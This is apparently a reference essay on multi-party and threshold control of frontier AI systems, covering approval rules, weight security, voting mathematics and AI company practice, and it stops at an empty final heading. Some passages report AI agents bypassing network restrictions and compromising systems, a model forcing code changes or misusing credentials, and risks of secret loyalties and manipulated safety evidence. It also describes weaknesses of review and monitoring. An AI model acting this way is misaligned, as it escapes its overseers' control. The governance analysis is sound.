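# Multi-party authorization and threshold control over frontier AI systems

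## What it means to hold an AI system jointly

Multi-party authorization means that a sensitive action goes ahead only after several people or organisations approve it, as with a safety-deposit box that has two locks. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, so that no single person, company or state could train, run, alter or release one alone. Some of the proposals are office routines, such as a second reviewer for every code change, and companies already use some of these. Others would require signatures from several governments before a chip could run a large job. The chips this requires, and much of the cryptography, exist only as designs and small experiments.

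### The model and what people do with it

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers show the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Fine-tuning follows, with further training on more specific data to give the model a skill or steer its behaviour. Inference means using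 the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Deployment means putting into use a working system that contains the model, within the company or among customers. Release means giving others access to the underlying model, either through an online service while the developer keeps the weights to itself, or by letting anyone download the weights.

Joint control could cover at least five separate acts:

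- Starting a training run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe chips that would need several states' approval before a large new run.
- Running the model. Approval might cover every single use, or a period of use on particular machines.
- Changing its instructions or values. Instructions usually sit in a system prompt, a text that the operator places ahead of the user's own words, and an employee can edit it without touching the weights. Values, in the sense of settled tendencies in the model's behaviour, come mostly from training, so changing them usually means fine-tuning.
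- Copying the weights to another machine, building or country.
- Releasing the weights for download. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, take up a point of the researcher Elizabeth Seger's: here one company makes a major decision about AI governance on everyone else's behalf.

A scheme that guards one of these acts can leave another unprotected. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, temporarily refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An employee had changed the system prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to a post by xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin reported by Fortune (2025). The weights were unchanged, so requiring two people to approve access to them would have made no difference.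 Fine-tuning leaves a wider gap. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research, and that any such run could produce a model that acts against its original rules.

Approving a model run does not by itself control what the model does once it is running. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions during internal training and security evaluations. These agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and parts of those at Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. Requiring more people to sign off on the evaluations would have made it clearer who was responsible for them, but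 would not have constrained the agents once the evaluations were under way.

The acts also differ in whether anyone can repair a mistake. Grok's prompts were public, users spotted the odd instruction, and xAI removed it. Nobody can recall a set of weights once it is published. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over any irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Copying or releasing weights therefore requires the approvals in advance, while quick review after the change may be enough for a prompt.

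### Shared governance and thresholds

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define shared model governance in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* as distributing control over a model's training or inference among several parties, so that neither training nor inference can go ahead without "the agreement of all parties". In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that each had to consent to every pass of data through it, both in training and in use.

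The definition requires unanimity and mentions only two of the five acts. Many schemes relax the unanimity requirement. Under a t-of-n threshold, any t of the n keyholders can authorize an act, and Reuel and colleagues' definition is the case in which t equals n. With a three-of-five threshold, for example, at least three of the five keyholders must approve. The keyholders might be engineers, companies or states. A threshold below unanimity lets work continue when one keyholder is absent or obstructive, but it also means that no single keyholder has a veto.

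Holding a key also falls short of control as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it. They ask for identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still helps, and who answer for it if they fail to. They separate technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the system at all, from institutional control, which depends on whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A threshold scheme provides only the authority, so the information, independence and time have to come from elsewhere and may be missing. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A keyholder who relied on those engineers for information would have had no reason to refuse anything in June.

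### Four strengths of enforcement

An act can "need" several approvals in different senses, depending on what obstacles a party would face if it went ahead without them.

A promise does not prevent a company from acting alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed his firm to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same level as employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Such access lets evaluators see a great deal but does not let them block the company's actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". A contract or a statute would increase the consequences of breaking such a promise and could give the outsider a right to stop the work, but someone would still have to enforce that right.

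A supervised procedure relies on people and office software to prevent unauthorized actions. For example, Forethought recommends having more than one person review all code that goes into a model, assigning different teams to different stages of development, and requiring permission from multiple parties before anyone uses a model without its usual safeguards. Such procedures work as long as staff cannot bypass them, but someone at xAI did. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI then promised further checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, which was presumably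 also the purpose of the original process. This account comes from xAI itself, and the company did not specify how many people could bypass the reviewers.

A cryptographic lock makes the model useless without each party's contribution, so it does not depend on anybody following a procedure. Reuel and colleagues describe two ways to build one. In secure multi-party computation, the model's creator splits each weight into shares and distributes them to holders, who compute together without any of them seeing the full weights. In homomorphic encryption, a computer works directly on encrypted numbers, and reading the result takes every party's private key. Bluemke and colleagues find such methods attractive because they shift enforcement from legal penalties after a violation to limits that prevent it. However, Reuel and colleagues report that even the best encrypted deep learning ran about a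 hundred times slower than ordinary deep learning. Martic and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs less computation, in which each party holds a different part of the network, though its security depends on how hard the missing part is to retrain.

The last and strongest form is hardware that will not work without approval. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, a small security chip called a guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and can inspect everything that goes in or out. It blocks any job that breaks the rules, and can shut the AI chip down if the owner fails to install a regular update, due every three months, for example. Trying to open the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and can also destroy the AI chip if the parties have chosen that setting. Either the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could write the rules. The design is meant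 to resist even a government that has the chips in its own building. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. Reuel and colleagues are less confident, and note that there is little evidence so far that tamper-proofing works in practice.

### Why anyone would share control

The early technical papers gave largely commercial reasons for holding a model jointly. Martic and colleagues observed that a model gains value as developers train it over months or years, which makes it worth stealing. Bluemke and colleagues added that partners who pool data, chips and talent may want a say in how the profits are divided. The three later arguments are political.

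One purpose of joint control is to stop insiders or leaders from seizing power. Forethought argues that even dictators are constrained by their dependence on soldiers, officials and workers. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that constraint, because a leader could have them built to obey one person. Forethought also warns that a chief executive could have secret loyalties trained into systems that an army later buys, and that a handful of people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. All of this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote in April 2025. If one accepts that assumption, the weights need protection even from the company's most senior people, and security that the chief executive can switch off does not provide it. These concerns explain the interest in permissions that no one person can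 grant, and in contracts that give company and government a veto over each other's most dangerous projects.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader bent on taking power could start by removing many of the safeguards. But it argues that no single party can remove some of them, such as technically enforced contract terms, and that the rest become harder to remove as they become better established. Leaders may also never plan to take power if they see no clear opportunity. These arguments have some force against a gradual slide into abuse, but less against someone who already commands the loyalty of the other keyholders.

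Another reason is to reassure rivals who fear being shut out. Petrie and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that the leading state quickly gains a massive technological advantage. Other states that foresee this might take military action to prevent it. They would have less reason to do so if large training runs needed their approval. A milder measure would let a rival state use the leader's model privately on secured chips, without being able to modify it or pass it on. This addresses the fear of exclusion more directly than a veto does, because it gives the rival the model's benefits rather than only the power to block training.

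The remaining reason concerns promises about values. Suppose the leader of an AI project promises not to build one set of answers to contested moral and political questions into its systems, and to leave those questions for wider deliberation later. The promise is easy to make, but outsiders have little reason to believe it while the leader can retrain the model at will. The stakes are high because, according to Forethought, the winners of an AI-enabled coup could use AI systems to preserve their goals indefinitely. If changing the model's values required keys held by people who disagreed with the leader, the promise would no longer depend on goodwill. This extends a more general point from Bluemke and colleagues, who suggest that a firm might share governance with an outsider to prove that it complies with a norm or law, because the outsider would then know how and when the model is used.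 Extending the point to values is a large step, because a chip can measure training compute, but testing a model's behaviour in a way its developer cannot game is, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a difficult open problem.

These aims call for different keyholders. An independent board member and a government official might be enough to check a chief executive, but the official does not protect against the head of state, and neither would reassure a rival power. A single international project would be natural to hold jointly, but Forethought advises against centralising development unless other risks require it, because a lone project with a large lead leaves no one else competent to check its models for secret loyalties.

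### One copy of a model

In every scheme in this family, a key guards only a particular copy of the weights. Weights are information, and whoever receives information controls its use from then on, generally without any technical limit on sharing it further. Bluemke and colleagues call this the "copy problem". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes published weights as arrays of numbers that people can copy and redistribute freely and indefinitely. A thief or disaffected keyholder who obtains an unguarded copy needs chips to run it, but no further signatures. Secured hardware could reduce this problem by encrypting the weights before they leave a chip, so that only certain other chips can decrypt them.

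Locking a model's weights, however, does not prevent another developer from reaching similar abilities independently or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly produce abilities beyond those of the model it imitates, but can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose weights stay private. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the advanced models that anyone can download tend to trail the best private ones by only several months.

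A lead of several months may still be worth guarding. It could be long enough for a coup, or for a rival state to become alarmed, and a newcomer building a leading system from scratch still needs hundreds of millions of dollars and a great many chips. But a veto over the release of one model protects the public only until someone outside the agreement catches up. Keyholders who want longer protection have to bring the other developers, or the supply of chips, under the agreement as well.

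## How many approvals to require, and from whom

A group that holds keys jointly can approve an action that should not happen, such as releasing a dangerous model, or block one that should, such as an urgent security fix. A higher threshold makes wrongful approval rarer and wrongful blocking more common. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes this trade-off for committees that vote on investment projects. Much of its reasoning applies to keyholders, although the keyholders of an AI system may not meet its assumptions.

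### The two errors

Suppose that n keyholders vote under a t-of-n threshold, each judging the proposal alone. Let a be the chance that a keyholder approves an action that should not happen, and r the chance that a keyholder refuses one that should. If the keyholders err independently, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, the chances for the group are:

- Wrongful approval = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to i = n
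- Wrongful blocking = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − t + 1 to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. As an example, let every keyholder err 10% of the time in either direction. Under a two-of-three threshold, a bad action passes if exactly two keyholders err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%) or if all three do (0.1%), which makes 2.8%. The same sums for other thresholds give:

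| Approvals needed | Wrongful approval | Wrongful blocking | Members in the smallest blocking group | Number of smallest groups able to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 5 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 3 | 10 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 2 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 1 | 1 |

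Suppose each keyholder independently approves 10% of bad proposals and refuses 10% of good ones. Requiring approval from two keyholders instead of one cuts wrongful approval tenfold but nearly doubles wrongful blocking. Requiring approval from any two of three makes both errors rarer than with a single keyholder. More keyholders can therefore improve accuracy, but they spend more time on reviews in total. Asking them one after another saves some of that time. If all five must approve and the review stops at the first refusal, a bad proposal takes 1.1 reviews on average and a good one 4.1, instead of five each. However, this delays good proposals, which have to wait for every reviewer in turn.

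The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one ratio, the expected loss if all bad proposals went ahead divided by the expected gain if all good ones did. With 10% error rates, moving from three-of-five to four-of-five lowers the wrongful approval rate by 0.81 percentage points and raises the wrongful refusal rate by 7.3 points, so it is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 9. Moving from four-of-five to five-of-five lowers wrongful approvals by another 0.045 points and raises wrongful refusals by another 33, which is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 729. If half of all proposals were bad, a wrongful approval would have to be more than 729 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal to justify requiring all five approvals.

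Publishing the weights of a model that helps people build weapons might do serious harm, while a routine fine-tuning run probably would not. So it makes sense for the same keyholders to use a high threshold for releases, a low one for urgent repairs, and perhaps a third for changing the rules themselves.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that the members are equally able, want the same thing, and differ only in their judgement of each project. Engineers who review a colleague's code come fairly close to this, but rival governments do not. A government that refuses to let a competitor train a model may be correctly pursuing its own interests, and adding more voters will not average out its refusal as it would a random mistake.

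The error rates may also depend on the rule, as Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge, though their main results hold the rates fixed. A keyholder who knows that four others will check a proposal may read it less carefully. If this raised each person's error rate from 10% to 25%, a three-of-five vote would approve bad actions 10.4% of the time, slightly more often than one careful person would. The formulas also describe a single vote, but an executive can bring a rejected request back. If each vote were independent and error rates stayed at 10%, ten attempts would get a bad action past a three-of-five vote about 8% of the time.

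### Blocking groups and lost keys

If m of the n keyholders refuse, n − m can still approve. The action fails when n − m is less than the threshold t, so the smallest group that can block it has n − t + 1 members. Three people can block an action under three-of-five, two under four-of-five and one under unanimity. With a fixed number of keyholders, each additional approval required reduces the number of people needed to block an action by one.

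If any three of five keyholders can approve an action, someone who wants a bad action approved needs to win over only one of ten possible groups, and will look for the three people who are easiest to bribe, threaten or deceive. Requiring approval from more than half the keyholders ensures that any two groups able to act share at least one member. If only two of five were required, one pair could authorise a model's release while a separate pair authorised its deletion.

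A lost key blocks approval just as a refusal does, so a t-of-n scheme can survive the loss of at most n − t keys, and a scheme requiring unanimity can survive none. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body of academic cryptographers, announced an election for seven posts using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part, and the association had to annul the election. Yung resigned as trustee. According to Turner, a journalist who reported on the association's statement, the association would appoint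 a replacement, give trustees clearer written procedures and move to a two-of-three threshold for the rerun.

If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, three-of-three would fail in 5.9% of elections and two-of-three in 0.12%. In exchange, the association accepted that any two trustees could collude in a way the old design had prevented. After losing a key, the association could hold the vote again, which Heise's *WTF* described as another month of voting. An AI company that lost the only keys to its encrypted weights might have to retrain the model from scratch.

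### When anyone may act, and when anyone may refuse

Without joint control, any developer of a frontier model can release it alone, which amounts to a one-of-n threshold across the industry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too many harmful actions even when everybody means well. In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value V plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution F. When V is negative, the chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, because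 the initiative goes ahead if even the most optimistic of the four estimates is positive.

When approval must be unanimous, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would serve the common good. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so it avoids both this problem and the opposite one, where any member can act alone and too much gets done. In a five-agent version of their model, majority voting did almost as well as agents who knew the true value. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on Sah and Stiglitz's theory, likewise finds that organisations are usually suboptimal if they require every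 level to approve or let any one unit approve alone.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the successes better, and that the unilateralist's curse could have done some good in societies that otherwise suppressed initiative too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes up the objection. For AI, the objection seems strongest where employees want to disclose a danger, which a joint-control scheme need not cover. It is weaker for releasing weights, because a release made by one mistaken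 optimist cannot be undone.

Research on property rights gives another reason to be wary of requiring unanimity. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller argued that many Moscow storefronts stood empty in the 1990s, while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods, because too many parties held a right to exclude others from each shop. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modelled this as a village car park where every driver needs a green permit from one owner and a red permit from another. The amount drivers will pay falls linearly from a, when the car park is empty, to zero at Q₀ cars. A single owner would charge a/2 and attract half of Q₀. Two owners who set their prices separately charge a/3 each, so drivers pay 2a/3 in total and only a third of Q₀ come. With n owners, use falls to Q₀/(n + 1). Five owners would attract a sixth of Q₀ and together earn 56% of what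 a single owner could, because each ignores the revenue the other four lose when it raises its price.

States with vetoes over training runs might each demand chips, money or access in return for a signature, like owners who can each block the use of a shared resource. Requiring fewer than all the signatures would weaken each state's position, because a developer refused by one could turn to another. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, an essay in *The Wealth of the Commons*, says that close-knit owners can sometimes organise to overcome this problem. A few companies that deal with one another constantly might manage this more easily than hostile governments.

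Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge some of the analogy's limits. Officials who issue permits may not want payment and may need a reason to refuse, while a zealot may turn down any compensation. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls their formal model incorrect even on conventional economic assumptions. The most important difference for AI is that the model treats an empty parking space as waste if a single owner would have filled it. Keyholders exist partly to prevent some training runs and releases, so a fall in activity does not by itself show that a veto has failed.

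### Choosing keyholders who fail separately

The low error rates above hold only if keyholders err independently. If two of three keyholders obey the same authority, their votes decide every result under a two-of-three threshold. The group then errs whenever the authority does, 10% of the time, so the scheme is no safer than a single key. If the authority wants a harmful action approved, the group will always approve it. A three-of-five threshold is less vulnerable to two such keyholders. When their shared authority makes only honest mistakes, both error rates rise from 0.86% to 2.8%. When it deliberately pushes a harmful action, it still needs at least one mistaken approval from the other three keyholders, which it will get 27% of the time.

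Keyholders can depend on a common authority without anyone having planned it. A government can order everyone within its jurisdiction to sign, or arrest those who refuse. An employer can dismiss keyholders who refuse, so if five engineers at one company hold keys, its chief executive may effectively control all five. A flaw in signing software they all use could give an intruder every key.

Shared advice is harder to notice, because the keyholders may be honest and free to refuse. Suppose that five of them rely on the same AI system to summarise safety tests, and that in 5% of dangerous cases it misses the danger and all five approve. No threshold can then bring the rate of wrongful approval below 5%, whereas five people judging independently under a unanimity rule would reach 0.001%. This weakens the case for unanimity where the stakes are highest, because moving from four-of-five to five-of-five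 would still block many more legitimate requests but would not reduce the error that all five share.

One remedy is to specify where the approvals must come from. Sah and Stiglitz observe that two subcommittees, both of which must approve, can do at least as well as one committee if their sizes and thresholds are right. Suppose a company and a government each have three keyholders, and the chief executive controls all the company's keys. Under a plain four-of-six rule, a harmful action passes if at least one official mistakenly approves it, which has a 27% chance. If the rule instead requires two of three approvals from each side, at least two officials must be mistaken, and the chance falls to 2.8%. But when all six keyholders are independent, the divided rule wrongly blocks more good actions, 5.5% against 1.6% for four-of-six.

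The same idea can apply to equipment. In *Part III* of a series on chips with guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each design and make one of these processors to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the device might lock if they disagreed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to compromise it. Countries outside the blocs could also rely on the device, provided the blocs did not collude. This is in effect a two-of-two threshold, so a fault in either processor could also stop legitimate work.

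Choosing who holds a key takes more than checking that the candidates are independent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among everyone able to carry out an initiative leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the initiative was a bad idea. A council made up only of frontier AI developers would be biased towards going ahead for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, which could mean millions of people. In another of their examples, five nations are each capable of altering the climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. A company that wanted a say over its competitors' releases while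 keeping sole control of its own would be in the same position as the fifth nation.

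## Two-person approval inside AI companies

The easiest keyholders for an AI company to find are its own employees. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed that nobody at a frontier AI company have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time and give a business reason. Large technology companies already worked this way. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. It thought that even young laboratories could implement the rule, and suggested that governments require it of the AI and cloud companies they buy from.

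### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Engineers' accounts cannot open model weights by default. An engineer who needs access, for example to trace a fault, files a request and explains in writing why she needs it. She proves her identity with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. A second person approves or refuses the request when she makes it. Approved access lasts for a limited period and ends automatically. Anthropic also logs security events centrally and uses software to search the logs for suspicious activity.

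Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists further conditions on access. Systems containing weights accept logins only from devices that the company manages and has approved. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Even a valid credential fails if the request comes from outside approved network locations.

Under two-person approval, an attacker who steals an engineer's password gains very little. The attacker would also need the engineer's security key and an approved device, and would have to convince a colleague that the request was justified. Even then, the access would last only a limited time. Security staff also have less to monitor, because few permissions are open at any moment.

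The second person checks the request but not the work that follows. Under a strict two-person rule, each person can see and stop what the other does, so the approver would have to stay and watch. Security also depends on who picks the approver. Suppose twenty employees can approve requests, and each would independently approve 5% of bad ones. If one of them, an engineer with bad intentions, gets a single randomly assigned approver, she succeeds 5% of the time. If she can try all nineteen colleagues in turn, she succeeds 62% of the time. Showing each approver the earlier refusals would remove most of that advantage.

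### What RAND asks for at each level

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out how much protection a company needs against increasingly capable thieves. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and national security officials, and defined five security levels. The requirements for approval grow as follows:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approval and access |
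| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | No second approver. Only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log shows who opened the weights and when. |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | No second approver. Employees log in with hardware keys, and nobody can edit the logs. |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two people approve each update to sensitive code. Several people, including a key executive, approve each new copy of the full weights. Nobody has persistent access. |
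| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait, for example, 24 hours, so that others can block them. No one or two people can physically reach the machines without further approval. |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nobody works with the system alone. Several people approve any information leaving the isolated network. |

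The second approver first appears at level 3 because the lower levels are not designed to stop insiders, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. RAND also considers it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval. Many organisations allow such a bypass for emergencies, and experts told RAND that some operations or legal staff may have emergency access to every relevant encryption key. An attacker who gained access through one of them would not need to deceive an approver.

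The waiting period at level 4 guards against an attacker who controls several employees' devices. Such an attacker could propose a change from one account and approve it from another overnight, and the log would show that two people had agreed. A day's delay gives the real employees a chance to notice the change before it takes effect.

RAND's level 3 also limits what authorized users can do. They cannot read the weights directly and have to work through restricted software. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher can take 1 gigabyte of output a month from the machine holding the weights. A frontier model may take up 1,000 gigabytes, but RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of that or less, since compressed or partial copies still work. At a tenth, one researcher would need more than eight years to take the model out. The quota is much less effective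 against a group, since fifty researchers, the most accounts RAND's example allows, would need only two months.

These measures slow research, and the experts disagreed about how many were worth it. They largely agreed on RAND's first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. The third level allows 100 people to have output-limited access and 20 to copy the weights. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5.

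### Whom Anthropic's controls are meant to stop

Anthropic's 2025 measures share several features with RAND's third level, including time-limited access, a second approver, and extra reviews for some changes to security code. But RAND designed its third level to stop insiders, while Anthropic's measures cover only what it calls basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it. Anyone able to file a request like the engineer's counts as a "sophisticated insider", and Anthropic does not promise protection against them in its standard. In February 2026 the company repeated this exclusion and said that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

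Approval by a colleague may deter or catch a dishonest engineer, but Anthropic's stated aim is the narrower one of making a single compromised user account less likely to expose the weights. This is a serious limit for joint control because the people most able to misuse a model are those with a right to request access.

The published scope is also narrower than what Anthropic aimed for in 2023. The 2025 document describes the procedure for access to weights. The *Risk Report* extends it to "other sensitive resources" without listing them, and Anthropic withheld part of the entry, citing public safety. In 2025 the company still counted reducing exceptions and bypasses among its unfinished tasks. It also runs models with outside partners, and requires them to have several people review code and to use approval controls for model deployments. A partner with weak security could undermine these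 protections because, as RAND points out, thieves need only one poorly guarded copy.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, though outside auditors examined the early design and suggested improvements. The controls are also changing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive hacking was the main reason for changes throughout that edition, including its appendix on weight security.

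### Changing or using a model without copying it

RAND's study covered only the theft, copying and imitation of model weights. It excluded tampering with a model and misuse of legitimate access, which both matter to the risk of a takeover from within because an insider who can redirect the company's own copy doesn't need to steal one.

Two-person approval is easiest to apply to the system prompt. In the first Grok incident, an xAI employee edited the prompt without asking anyone, so companies need a rule that a second person must approve every edit. In the second, someone bypassed the review process, so companies also need software that blocks an edit from being published without that approval, which is the standard RAND applies to security code. Further instructions to staff would not have the same effect.

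Fine-tuning is harder to guard. One of RAND's suggested interfaces lets trusted researchers train a model without reading its weights. They submit examples and corrections, and the protected machine updates the weights. This design protects the weights from copying, but an authorized researcher could still train the model to have new loyalties. The second person would have to approve the training data and the training goal as well as the access. This takes far more work than approving a login, because a reviewer may have to judge a very large set of examples, few of which look suspicious on their own.

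Changes to a company's model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave, also need their own approval rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for training that departs from its public specification, which it calls a constitution. That could expose an employee who secretly trains a model to favour somebody. It would not help if a leader could rewrite the constitution alone, because the training would then match the document. Publishing changes to the specification would let outsiders object.

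Forethought's recommendations address more of these risks than approval requirements for model weights do. They include extra code reviewers and separate teams for each stage of development, so anyone planting a secret loyalty would need help, or careless colleagues, in several teams. They also include joint permission for using a model without its usual safeguards, which is aimed at leaders who keep powerful models to themselves.

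A 2026 incident shows why the use of models needs its own rule, separate from the one for weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that lets software send requests to Anthropic's models. They used the models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, so even a perfect approval system for weights would not have prevented the misuse.

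Anthropic supplies American national security users with Claude Gov, a version of its model that refuses fewer sensitive requests. According to the *Risk Report*, these users need at least a Secret clearance and work on accredited networks, and Anthropic does not monitor what they do. A clearance shows that the government trusts a person in general, but it does not require anyone else to agree to a particular use. Forethought's recommendation would add that requirement.

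### Reviewing code that a model wrote

In traditional two-person code review, one person writes a change and another reads it. By February 2026 Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on Claude for coding. If an employee asks Claude for a change and approves the result, only one person has judged it. With a second reviewer, two people have judged it, but perhaps less closely than in traditional review if neither has worked through the code line by line. If a team also produces three times as many changes and its reviewers have no more hours, they can spend only a third as much time on each change.

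Anthropic found signs of weak review among its own staff. Most users of its coding tool, Claude Code, automatically approved code changes and simple commands. Other commands usually needed a person's approval, but this check appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because almost all such requests are harmless, so people stop being careful. Employees give these approvals while they are working, which does not prove that a colleague who reviews the finished change is equally careless. But a colleague who sees hundreds of harmless changes would also be tempted to review them less carefully.

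Anthropic has added automated reviewers. For more than 90% of employees, a supervisor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least a tenth of code edits and commands, and the actions that led up to them. It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model filters out common false alarms, and software summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 original alerts.

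In early tests the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks designed to be subtle. It also caught all 37 attacks in a second set, 98% of 46 in a third, and all five cases that researchers made by altering real sessions. These are good results for a first version, but the tests did not include the next step, a filter that could discard a real attack. The researchers also did not keep revising the altered sessions until they got past the supervisor, as a determined insider might.

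Automated review also weakens the independence that makes a second approval valuable. Claude writes code at Anthropic, and since 2025 it has helped review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Two versions of Claude may overlook the same flaw. If somebody had trained a secret loyalty into the models, both the one writing the code and the one reviewing it might have that loyalty. Anthropic acknowledges a related danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it advises developers of highly capable systems to consider whether AI has manipulated evidence about its own safety.

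The approval rules also have to apply to the models. In very rare cases, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to force changes into the main version of a codebase, or used login credentials in ways that its user had not intended. Software that lets nobody skip review would block forced changes from both people and models. It would be sensible to keep the most sensitive material small enough for two people to read properly, and to leave routine code to automated review. The sensitive material would include prompts, training data and the approval software itself. RAND similarly recommends that companies at level 4 shrink the critical parts of a system until staff can check them comprehensively, often by hand.

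### Whether a chief executive can overrule the system

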